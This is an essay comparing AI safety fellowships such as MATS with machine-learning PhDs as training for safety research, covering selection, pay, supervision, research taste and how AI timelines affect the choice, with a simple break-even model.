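# Fellowships or a PhD as training for AI safety research

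## What does each route offer, and what is being compared?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because a system pursues aims nobody intended or because people misuse it. Most of it is technical work, in which researchers run experiments on AI models or develop mathematical theories of how such systems behave. A smaller part, AI governance, deals with laws, institutions and company policy. Newcomers hear a lot of advice about two kinds of training, fellowships and PhDs. A fellowship is a funded programme, usually of ten weeks to six months, in which the participant does a research project under a mentor. A PhD takes three to seven years at a university and ends in a thesis.

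Which route is better depends partly on the job a person wants. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan distinguish research leads from research contributors. Leads generate and select research ideas, set direction and decide how to respond to results. Contributors mainly carry out research whose direction others have set, often as engineers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* makes the same distinction, but adds that it is blurring at some large laboratories. Contributors need to be very good programmers. Leads can get by with less programming skill, but they need research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in.

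### How a fellowship works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a large fellowship run by a nonprofit in Berkeley and London, and 631 people have been through it since late 2021. Its next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, and MATS covers their housing, meals and travel. They also get a compute budget for running experiments on AI models, of up to $16,000 a month in technical subjects and $8,000 in others.

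The general application for that cohort was due by 6 September 2026. It asked for applicants' background, two answers of a few hundred words each and the names of two referees, and it included a 20-minute reasoning test. The next stage depends on the subject. For empirical work, MATS gives applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding test alone takes three to five hours. Those who pass rank the "streams" they would like to join, each of which consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and then rank them. MATS matches the two sets of rankings and sends offers in November.

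MATS's *Summer 2026* guidance compares choosing streams to applying to PhD supervisors, and in both cases people do not always get the one they wanted. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of the 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream, and 61% joined one of their top three.

MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. About two thirds of the applicants who missed out did so before any mentor had looked at their application. That summer MATS used a language model to score applications against a rubric. For empirical applicants, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The research part of the score fell by 40% if an applicant's research experience was far from the streams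 they wanted.

MATS takes people who have never worked in machine learning, but it is not a beginner's course. Applicants with no research to show start low in the ranking. The organisers suggest options for them including a smaller programme, a self-directed project, or a master's degree or PhD with a good supervisor.

A fellow normally works 40 hours a week on a research project. The project is chosen in the early weeks, and streams differ a lot in who chooses it. In one stream, which pools mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week, submit their preferences, and start work on their assigned projects in week two. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. In a more philosophical stream, on when people could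 justifiably trust an AI system, mentor and fellow talk until they agree on a topic, ideally by the second week.

Fellows can expect to meet with their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. MATS (2026) describes two milestones in the twelve weeks. The first has usually been a written research plan, and the second is a poster at a closing symposium.

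After that, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, currently at $7,680 a month. Reviewers decide based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. More than 80% of applicants get the extension, and about three quarters of all fellows take part in it. MATS estimates that about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme falls in this second phase, when it expects them to work with considerable autonomy. The typical MATS fellow therefore spends nine to fifteen months in the programme, rather than the three months cited in most arguments about PhDs.

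Other programmes vary in length. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months in Berkeley and pays $8,400 a month, with about $15,000 a month for compute in empirical research. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for people interested in governance, lasts three months in London and pays £12,000 in total. MATS has also begun to vary its format. Its first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, ending on 4 December 2026, and MATS now also has a Residency for up to 30 people a year. When Ryan Kidd of MATS was raising money for the Residency, the plan was for it to last one to two years, a fair fraction of the length of a doctorate.

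### How a machine learning PhD works

Many American PhD programmes close their applications in mid-December for a start the following September, so about nine months pass between the deadline and the first day, compared with four and a half for the current MATS cohort. Applicants need about three letters of reference, a statement of purpose and a fee of around $80 for each university. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, estimates that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of work.

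That leaves out the years spent becoming a plausible applicant. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper, a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, and references, preferably from academics in the field. Much of this guidance dates from about 2023, and the bar may well be higher now. Some people spend a year or two as research assistants to reach it.

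In the UK, many funded PhD places are in Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit students in yearly groups. Stephen McAleese, commenting on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, put the acceptance rate at the AI centres at about 10%. Comparing this with the 5.7% rate at MATS does not show which is harder to get into, because the applicants differ. One person can also apply to ten doctoral programmes in the same winter, which makes their chance of getting into at least one higher than their chance at any single programme.

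PhD students in the United States seldom pay full tuition. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, 87% of those who earned a computer science doctorate in 2024 had received tuition remission. A funded place usually comes with a living stipend too. Gleave and colleagues expect support to be nearly guaranteed for three to five years, whereas a fellow has to look for the next source of income within months. A PhD is weaker on compute. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a first-hand account by someone who left an AI safety doctorate in Germany and had regularly dropped ideas for experiments there for lack of computing power.

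American PhD students begin with courses. At Georgia Tech, the machine learning PhD requires four core courses, five electives and two courses from an outside subject, then a qualifying exam, a thesis proposal and a defence. The courses support the research. Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning PhD Handbook* (2026) gives the programme's central goal as training students "to perform original, independent research", and students demonstrate that ability by defending a dissertation. MATS offers seminars and workshops but no degree, so it is a poor fit for people who want structured coursework or a credential.

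On paper, the two routes offer similar supervision. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions perhaps one meeting a week, with a supervisor who may not be an expert in the student's topic. If each weekly meeting lasts an hour, a twelve-week fellowship provides twelve hours with a mentor and a five-year doctorate provides well over two hundred. But a PhD student may not get all those hours. 80,000 Hours warns of long periods with very little supervision or feedback, and says it is difficult to tell in advance whether a supervisor will be good. Some programmes reduce this risk by requiring more than one adviser. CMU Portugal's *Ph.D. in Machine Learning*, a joint degree with Carnegie Mellon University, requires at least two. The freedom to choose a topic also varies. Some professors hire students for specific grant-funded projects, and those students may have less say over the research question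 than fellows in the looser MATS streams.

The best figures on how long a PhD takes are American. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, people who earned a computer science doctorate in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and 6.8 years from the start of graduate school. These medians exclude people who quit.

Figures for Europe are rougher and come from two commercial sites. Grad Coach's *How long does a PhD take* reports that a UK funder pays for 3.5 years of full-time study. AcademicJobs' *Decoding PhD Durations* puts European doctorates at three to four years, which is about the best available estimate for Germany. Part of the gap with America arises because European students usually complete a master's degree first, and that time isn't counted.

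All of this concerns doctorates in machine learning. A doctorate for governance work would more often be in political science, law or economics. GovAI has no strict degree requirements for its fellows.

### What the choice is between

The alternative to a PhD is a fellowship followed by several years of something else, which might be a job, independent research on grants, or further study. The twelve weeks at MATS are only about 4% of the length of the median American computer science doctorate, so a PhD teaches a person more than the fellowship alone.

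Someone who applies for a PhD in December 2026 would start in September 2027 and, at the median American pace, finish in mid-2033. Someone who instead applies to the MATS summer cohort would start on 1 June 2027 and, with the extension, finish between March and September 2028. The MATS fellow would then have roughly five years before the PhD student graduates, and what they do in those years will probably matter more than the fellowship did. How much a 2033 finish should worry the PhD applicant depends on their timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive.

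Much of the published argument does not compare fellowships with PhDs. The best-known essay in favour of PhDs, by Gleave and colleagues, compares a PhD with working as a research contributor and with independent research, but not with a fellowship. It is still relevant because a fellow may go on to do either of those things, though it does not address whether having done a fellowship first changes the comparison. It might, because one of the essay's criticisms of independent research is that people do it alone and without a mentor. Someone leaving a fellowship has at least met some mentors and possible collaborators.

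The case against a PhD has a similar gap. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists fellowships among the alternatives, but most of its arguments are about companies and nonprofits, where researchers learn which problems are urgent and can get their solutions adopted. These are reasons to prefer a job there to a PhD, and they favour a fellowship only to the extent that it leads to such a job.

Many people do both, in either order. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in summer 2022, then started a PhD at CHAI, an AI safety research group at UC Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, has also done both a machine learning PhD and a MATS fellowship, according to MATS. In the cohort before summer 2026, 28% of MATS applicants were at doctoral level, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. A commenter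 on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that PhD students can also do fellowships during their doctorate.

Doing a fellowship first can strengthen a later PhD application. Fellows in the pooled stream at MATS often get funding to finish their project afterwards, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. References from mentors are less certain to help, because many mentors work at companies and admissions committees tend to prefer academics. A fellowship also lets people find out whether they like research before they commit to a PhD. Fellows can apply for PhDs and jobs in the same winter, and they only have to choose between the two if they get both kinds of offer.

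## If transformative AI may come soon, is a PhD too slow?

A five-year PhD that starts in September 2027 ends in autumn 2032. If transformative AI arrives before then, the student will have trained for a career that never starts, during the last years in which research could affect the outcome. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes this point briefly, and suggests direct work to people who mainly want a PhD for skills or credibility. Gleave and colleagues want more people to do PhDs, but they accept part of this argument. They think it takes about five years to become a research lead, which makes the goal unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. They think the case for becoming one is much stronger if transformative AI is ten years away, because that would leave about five years to use the skills.

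A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive covers a range of dates, but that comparison assumes a single date. Someone whose median estimate is ten years away still thinks AI might arrive in two or three. Most of the argument about urgency is about how to plan for that range.

### Lawsen's calculation

80,000 Hours refers its readers to a reply by Alex Lawsen, who was then one of its advisers but was not writing on its behalf. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) starts from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Users had predicted when there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their median answer was July 2027, but they gave only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 itself. They gave a 9% chance that it had already arrived, a 41% chance that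 it would arrive after January 2029 (then six years away), and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

Excluding the 9%, the chance that AGI would not have arrived by the end of a six-year delay was 41/91, or 45%. Lawsen assumed for the sake of argument that work done after AGI is worthless, and concluded that a career delayed by six years would keep 45% of its value. The delay would then be worthwhile if it multiplied the person's later impact by more than about 2.2.

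This calculation is rough and, if anything, understates the case for a PhD. The 45% is the chance of having any time left before AGI, which equals the share of value left only if the yearly risk of AGI stays constant. In the Metaculus forecast, that risk fell over time, and if AGI came late, even someone who started six years late would have decades to work. Filling in the curve between the dates Lawsen quotes gives a share nearer 60% and a break-even multiplier of about 1.7.

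Lawsen didn't want anyone to rely on the Metaculus numbers, because predictions of this kind are so unreliable. Lawsen thinks this uncertainty should flatten the distribution of arrival dates, which makes planning for a single date even less sensible. But Lawsen admits that a flatter distribution may also put more weight on AI arriving very soon.

Lawsen argues that personal fit can make a twofold difference to someone's impact. PhDs differ in how supportive the supervisor is, how much direction students get, how closely the research group works together and how many classes there are, and people differ in which of these they need. Some careers also require a PhD, or nearly do, so someone who skips it may enter a different career rather than start the same one six years earlier. The difference in impact between the two careers could be large in either direction. 80,000 Hours agrees that choosing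 a path that fits probably matters more than any delay. Neither offers data on how big these differences are, so these claims rest on the judgement of experienced career advisers. Lawsen also thinks many people shouldn't do a PhD, whatever their timelines.

Lawsen also argues that a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than a pure delay, although the first year or two of an American PhD can look a lot like more school. People who go straight into work also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. Lawsen gives two examples of useful research by PhD students, Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns wrote as a second-year PhD student. These show that PhD students can do useful research, but they were picked for being good, so they are weak evidence of what most PhD students do.

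The value of that work also depends on how soon AGI comes. Lawsen points out that if it comes soon, it will probably come from something like today's most advanced models, which are harder to study at a university than in a company. So a student's research is likely to be worth least if AGI comes before they can do any work after the PhD.

### How much better would a PhD have to make someone?

As an illustration, suppose the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived halves every *M* years. Direct work is worth one unit a year until transformative AI arrives and nothing afterwards. A PhD takes five years, and the student's work in that time is worth a fraction *p* of direct work.

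The chance that AI has still not arrived at the end of the PhD is *s* = 2^(−5/*M*). Because the yearly risk is constant, a career in direct work has a share *s* of its expected value after the first five years, and 1 − *s* during them. A PhD student gets *p*(1 − *s*) from the first five years. If the PhD multiplies later impact by *k*, they get *ks* from the rest. Setting the sum equal to 1 gives the multiplier needed to break even:

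*k* = (1 − *p*(1 − *s*)) / *s*

| *M* (years) | Chance AI has not arrived after five years | Multiplier needed if *p* = 0 | Multiplier needed if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 31% | 3.17 | 2.09 |

If *M* is 10 and the student's research is half as useful as direct work, the PhD has to make them only 21% better. If *M* is 3, it has to make them twice as good. Lowering *M* from 10 years to 3 makes a much bigger difference than lowering it from 20 to 10. A shorter PhD also requires a smaller multiplier. With *M* at 3 and *p* at 0, the required multiplier is 2.24 for a British PhD of three and a half years and 3.17 for a five-year one.

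Someone who thinks *M* is equally likely to be 3 or 20 has a break-even multiplier of 1.29 when *p* is 0, which is much closer to the figure for 20 than to the figure for 3. They can expect nearly seven times as many working years before AI arrives if *M* is 20, so that case accounts for most of the sum. Uncertainty about *M* therefore makes a PhD considerably more attractive, as long as a year of work is worth the same in both cases.

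The model assumes that the alternative to a PhD is useful work from day one, but in practice people have to find a job first and are then juniors for a while. This makes the PhD look worse than it is. The model also lets careers go on forever, which makes the PhD look slightly better than it is. With a 40-year career and *M* at 20, the multiplier for *p* = 0 rises from 1.19 to 1.27. Nobody in the model gets any warning that AI is close, so nobody has a reason to quit. Finally, a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens, an assumption that Lawsen's main critic disputed.

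### Is early work worth more?

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, commented under Lawsen's post that the 45% figure understated the urgency. Todd thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. An early recruit has longer to bring in others, so doing community-building work a year earlier makes it roughly 10–20% more valuable. Todd estimated that a year of such work in 2023 was worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year a decade later.

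Todd argued that research has serial dependencies, where one piece of work can't begin until another is finished, so a hundred people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years.

Adding this to the model considerably raises the required multipliers. If the value of work falls by a factor of 1.15 for each year it is delayed, then with *p* at 0.5 they become 1.70, 1.92 and 3.69 for *M* at 20, 10 and 3. A PhD then has to nearly double someone's later impact even if AI is probably a decade away.

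Todd also argued that people should act as if timelines were shorter than they think, because the community can have more impact if AI comes soon. If someone gives equal odds to short, medium and long timelines, it might be best for the community to put about 70% of its effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the others. This undercuts the reassuring result for the person torn between 3 and 20 years, because that result depended on giving the slow case more weight.

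Lawsen answered that work done after AGI probably isn't worthless, especially on Metaculus's definition of AGI, and that work done just before AGI benefits from a much better picture of what AGI will look like. Lawsen added that research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction.

Lawsen's best answer is that a PhD mostly removes someone's most junior years of work, which are the least valuable, whereas Todd's community-building example delays the same work. So a discount of 15% a year probably overstates the loss for anyone who would otherwise start in a junior role. It does apply to people who could already do senior work, such as an experienced engineer with an offer from a safety team. Todd accepted that there are reasons why work could become more valuable closer to AGI.

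Tristan Cook, another commenter, objected to the title. Cook agreed that people shouldn't plan around a single date and that fit matters, but thought neither point shows that timelines don't matter much. If most estimates have become shorter, Cook argued, the ideal number of people doing PhDs has probably fallen, and the bar for personal fit should rise. Lawsen replied that deciding first what share of a community should do what is usually a bad way to allocate talent. That doesn't really answer Cook, since individuals can raise their own bar without a central plan. On the figures in the table, Lawsen's title holds for someone whose *M* moves from 20 to 10 but fails for someone whose *M* moves from 10 to 3. Todd similarly thought that moving the median from 25 years to 20 changes little, but that the probability of AI within ten years could matter a lot.

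### How soon do forecasters expect it?

Forecasts made in 2026 are much further apart than 3 and 20 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which they published in November 2026, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

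Someone who starts a PhD in September 2027 would then have about an even chance of seeing this by the end of their first term. In the model, that corresponds to an *M* of little more than a year and, when *p* is 0, a break-even multiplier of around 20, which is more than any training could plausibly provide.

The other end of the range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. If *M* is 24 years, a PhD has to make someone only about 16% better, even if everything they do as a student is worthless.

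The two groups were asked about different things, but that hardly explains a gap of more than twenty years. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a lower bar than beating top experts. The system must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The price and agreement conditions could add some delay, but probably not decades.

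Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. By Todd's account, *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, and events moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and the panel's definition of AGI covers nearly every desk job in the economy.

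In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Less than three months later, their timelines had changed drastically, mainly because of one report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

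Someone deciding in December 2026 should probably treat an *M* of 3 or less as a serious possibility, but not a certainty. The Metaculus median of July 2027 looks much less extreme now than it did in 2023, when Lawsen told readers not to take it at face value.

### What does 80,000 Hours advise?

80,000 Hours' career review of technical safety research has a section headed "Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend (much) on timelines", which dates from 2023 and was still online in August 2026. The section is based on Lawsen's arguments and describes AI that transforms society as plausible by the end of the 2030s. It is weak evidence of what 80,000 Hours' advisers now tell people, because when 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it was narrowing its focus to AGI, it said it planned to keep its existing articles available.

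Todd struck a different tone in a more recent podcast interview, recorded in May 2026, where he set out a way to move into work on AI risk within months (summarised in Qureshi, 2026). People start with eleven essential readings and an introductory course, then work out whether they are better suited to operations, communications and policy, or technical research. They ask staff at the organisations they want to join what they should do in the next three months to become the best candidate. They also apply widely, including to fellowships, and build a project they can show employers. The summary does not mention a PhD.

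This contradicts the career review less than it seems to. When Todd says that people can get into roles in "just a couple of months", he means roles in operations, communications, policy and government. Todd doesn't say that anyone can become a research lead that fast. For governance, though, the advice does make a long doctorate harder to justify if time is short, because the quicker route leads to more of the jobs.

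Todd also described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A senior government official has far more influence today than a new graduate, so the official loses more by waiting. The graduate has more to gain from a few years of training, if there is time for them.

### Keeping both options open

Someone who is unsure how soon transformative AI will arrive can still apply to PhDs. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* gives this advice to people who have just finished a programme like MATS and have no firm plans. Applying takes much less time and effort than a PhD, and it doesn't commit anyone to starting one. But someone who misses the December 2026 deadlines generally can't start before autumn 2028. The post's author applied after a safety research programme and about a year of technical work, while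 still unsure whether a PhD was right. After getting a few good offers, the author became more convinced over the following months.

The option to start a PhD is worth more than usual this winter, because by September 2027 applicants will know whether AI research is speeding up as the AI Futures Project expects, and they can decide then whether to start. The post recommends telling the prospective supervisor that this might happen. An applicant who also gets into the MATS summer cohort could finish its twelve weeks before term begins, then choose between the PhD and the MATS extension.

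People can also start a PhD and leave. 80,000 Hours says that dropping out is relatively easy if evidence suddenly suggests that transformative AI will come sooner, and Lawsen notes that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. Moving from a job to a PhD is hard partly because of money. Gleave and colleagues write that a PhD stipend feels like a raise to someone straight out of an undergraduate degree but a massive pay cut to someone from industry.

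But leaving helps only if the warning comes early enough, as Lawsen also points out. If someone's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch. Someone who learns that AGI is further off than they thought can still change their plans, which is a reason to act as if timelines are short. The order of work in a PhD is also a problem, because an American student who quits after two years has done much of the coursework but may have only just begun to pursue their own ideas, which is the part that trains research leads.

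*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that many more students should quit, but that quitting is emotionally difficult because people feel they are failing or letting others down. Its author found it helpful to have decided, before starting, to reassess the PhD later and be ready to leave. A student who leaves may also upset their supervisor. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that this could harm the safety community, presumably because the supervisor may be less willing to take another student who cares about safety.

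People who drop out of a PhD may also struggle to get a second chance, according to *Should you do a PhD*, though its author is very unsure about this. If that's right, a student who quits because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong may have given up the PhD for good, while someone who turns down an offer can apply again the next winter.

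## Which route better trains someone to lead research?

A PhD is worth the time only if it makes people much better at research than other work would over the same years. One commenter on the essay by Gleave and colleagues thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, because the best research is far more valuable than the average. A threefold gain would justify a PhD even if the chance that transformative AI has not arrived halves every three years, as long as the student's own research is at least half as useful as direct work. But the commenter offered the number as an illustration, and nobody else in the discussion offered a measurement. The other participants argued instead about how people learn to lead research.

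### Learning to judge ideas

The essay came out in March 2024 and mostly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at UC Berkeley and runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Gleave and colleagues think people have to work on a range of projects and find out what fails to acquire research taste, and that just having ideas is rarely enough. Strong engineers and mathematicians can test more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results.

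Testing one idea can easily take six months. At that rate, someone working alone tests about ten ideas in five years, which isn't many to learn from. An experienced supervisor can often tell right away how promising an idea is, so a student who proposes one every week gets weekly feedback and hears the reasons behind it.

These answers are only predictions, though. A student who learns from nothing else will at best judge ideas as well as the supervisor does. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise students to learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. Students will eventually disagree with their own supervisor, and Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that they are becoming research leads. To find out who was right, students have to finish some projects, and a PhD gives them time for that. Gleave thinks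 three to five years is enough to try two or more ambitious, risky agendas.

The essay also suggests that students spend the first year or two working on other people's ideas, which needn't have anything to do with safety, and getting detailed feedback from someone with time to give it. Meanwhile, they should keep a list of their own ideas and write up the best as one- or two-page proposals. Safety researchers can tell them whether an idea would matter if it worked, and other AI researchers can tell them whether it is likely to work. They should move on to their own projects, and eventually to a research agenda, only after this stage. People who have already worked as research contributors may be able to skip the first stage, and they often pick up engineering skills faster in a company than they would in a PhD.

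A mentor saves less time where experiments are quick. Gleave gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, where working without a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage. If AI agents that write the code, or anything else, speed up experiments in other fields, that should weaken this part of the case for a PhD there too.

### When the supervisor is busy

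*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also assumes that people learn fastest from quick feedback, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Students often don't find out whether a project worked until a conference accepts the paper or someone uses the result, which may be long after they have finished. A supervisor with many students on different topics may not know any one topic well enough to give the quick verdicts that Gleave describes. Researchers at a company or nonprofit usually talk to their manager more often and have a team to learn from.

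The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Gleave and colleagues have in mind a PhD with a good supervisor in a top department, while the other author is considering a PhD without one. That author accepts that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution, and lists building research taste among the good reasons to do a PhD. Gleave and colleagues say that mentoring varies a lot between supervisors, and think an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

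Each essay also relies heavily on its author's own experience. Gleave enjoyed the PhD and had almost complete control over how to spend the time, while the other author was unhappy and unproductive and left. Experiences differ even within Germany, where the other author studied. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who did a PhD in Tübingen from 2020 to 2023, praised the talks, seminars and access to top professors, postdocs and students there in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. People tend to speak favorably of their former institute in interviews for its website, but Hobbhahn describes the kind of environment that Gleave recommends.

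One commenter on Gleave and colleagues' essay, who had done a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, was more sceptical about the training itself and guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. In a five-year PhD of about 10,000 working hours, that would be under 100 hours. This is one person's guess about another field, but if it is even roughly right, most of a PhD trains people to carry out research, which they could also learn in a job.

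Applicants can look into supervision before they accept an offer. Both essays recommend asking a supervisor's current students what the supervisor is like as a mentor. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, recommended machine learning PhDs, with the advice to find a supervisor who will have a lot of time for you. That may rule out some of the most famous professors.

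### Does a PhD teach good methods?

Another commenter on Gleave and colleagues' essay thought it had missed the most important objection. The commenter argued that many PhDs teach bad research methods and writing meant to sound clever rather than to explain, and that they can also make students possessive about ideas and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter concluded that almost any other job is better preparation for research than a PhD under a supervisor who doesn't produce clear and honest work.

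Gleave agreed that some research groups put publishing above everything else and that students should avoid them entirely, but rejected the conclusion. Gleave argued that PhD students learn some simple habits even without a stellar supervisor. They compare a new method with a baseline, such as the best existing method, to tell whether it is an improvement. They repeat each experiment with different random seeds, since a single good run may be luck, and they report confidence intervals to show how uncertain the result is. Gleave often found these habits missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher.

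This is a good argument for learning from someone careful, but a weaker one for spending five years at a university. A fellow whose mentor insists on baselines and repeated runs could learn to do both in one project. Gleave added that most people with flawed supervisors had become fine researchers, then conceded that PhD admissions might explain much of that. If universities mostly admit people who would have become good researchers anyway, their later success is weak evidence of what the training did.

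A PhD does push people to learn what others have already done. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports a complaint from natural language processing researchers that trainees in mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. It also cites David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was that they didn't know how to write the papers.

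PhD students have to learn to communicate their research, because their careers depend on publishing. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* divides a student's work into doing research and disseminating it, and warns against underestimating dissemination. Research leads need this skill too, since an agenda achieves little if nobody else can understand it or wants to work on it.

### Judging what matters for safety

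Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest gap in a PhD is that it does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety. Students learn to predict whether a project will work, which is only half of research taste. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* blames incentives, because in its author's experience academics often react to an idea by asking whether it would make a publishable and popular paper. *How to PhD* warns that a student who loses track of what has impact could finish less useful than they started and five years behind everyone else's thinking.

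Gleave suggests that students get this training elsewhere. They can pick a university where other people care about safety, go to safety workshops, work from a safety hub in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, or do an internship with a safety team. A fellowship also provides this training, which is probably its clearest advantage over a PhD. Fellows spend months among people who argue about which safety problems matter, with a mentor who has already chosen some.

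But a fellow can also absorb the mistakes of a small community. Transformer describes a field whose researchers, funders and training programmes are closely connected, so a few ideas can dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later scaled back some of its own work in the area. Someone who had learned research taste by predicting the judgement of interpretability mentors might not have expected that. Gleave's advice to learn from many researchers works best if they don't all think alike, and a university department offers a wider range of views.

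Working at a company doesn't guarantee good priorities either. Staff hear about urgent problems first, but they can't always work on them openly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. People hesitated to start projects they might not be able to publish.

### Can companies train research leads?

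Commenters on Gleave and colleagues' essay disagreed about who will train most of the field. One argued that only academia could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, and that MATS was impressive but tiny. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. The first, citing friends at Google and DeepMind, doubted that companies were set up to train people from scratch. Others replied that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, who get at least some mentoring. One of these commenters had joined OpenAI with no undergraduate degree, after publishing papers without much help, and now had a manager as a mentor, but warned that this was unusual.

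The bet was about alignment researchers in general, so companies could win it while training few research leads. Gleave argues that managers in companies often set the research agenda, which leaves engineers little chance to practise choosing their own. Safety nonprofits often have set agendas too, and more junior staff. Gleave also notes that most research leads in companies seem to have PhDs, but this is weak evidence that a PhD is better training, because many of them started when a PhD was the normal way in. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the people who lead interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

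Whether a company can train a research lead depends a lot on the team. One commenter thought five years as a research engineer built research skills at least as well as most PhDs, but had a vague sense that this was less true at DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. A candidate could ask how often the team's engineers go on to run their own projects.

### How much can a fellow learn in a few months?

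Fellowships give frequent feedback. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and MATS fellows get about twice that, from someone who works on their topic. If the weekly meetings continue through the extension, a fellow has between 38 and 64 of them. A PhD student who gets only Gleave's minimum has about 130 in five years, so the longest fellowships offer about half as much contact as a PhD with that minimum, in about a quarter of the time.

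Fellows get much less of the slower kind of feedback. In a year or so they may finish one or two projects, so they rarely find out whether their mentor's predictions were right. They may also get little practice at choosing a project, because in some streams mentors set the direction and fellows work more like research contributors. Fellows get more practice in the looser streams and during the extension.

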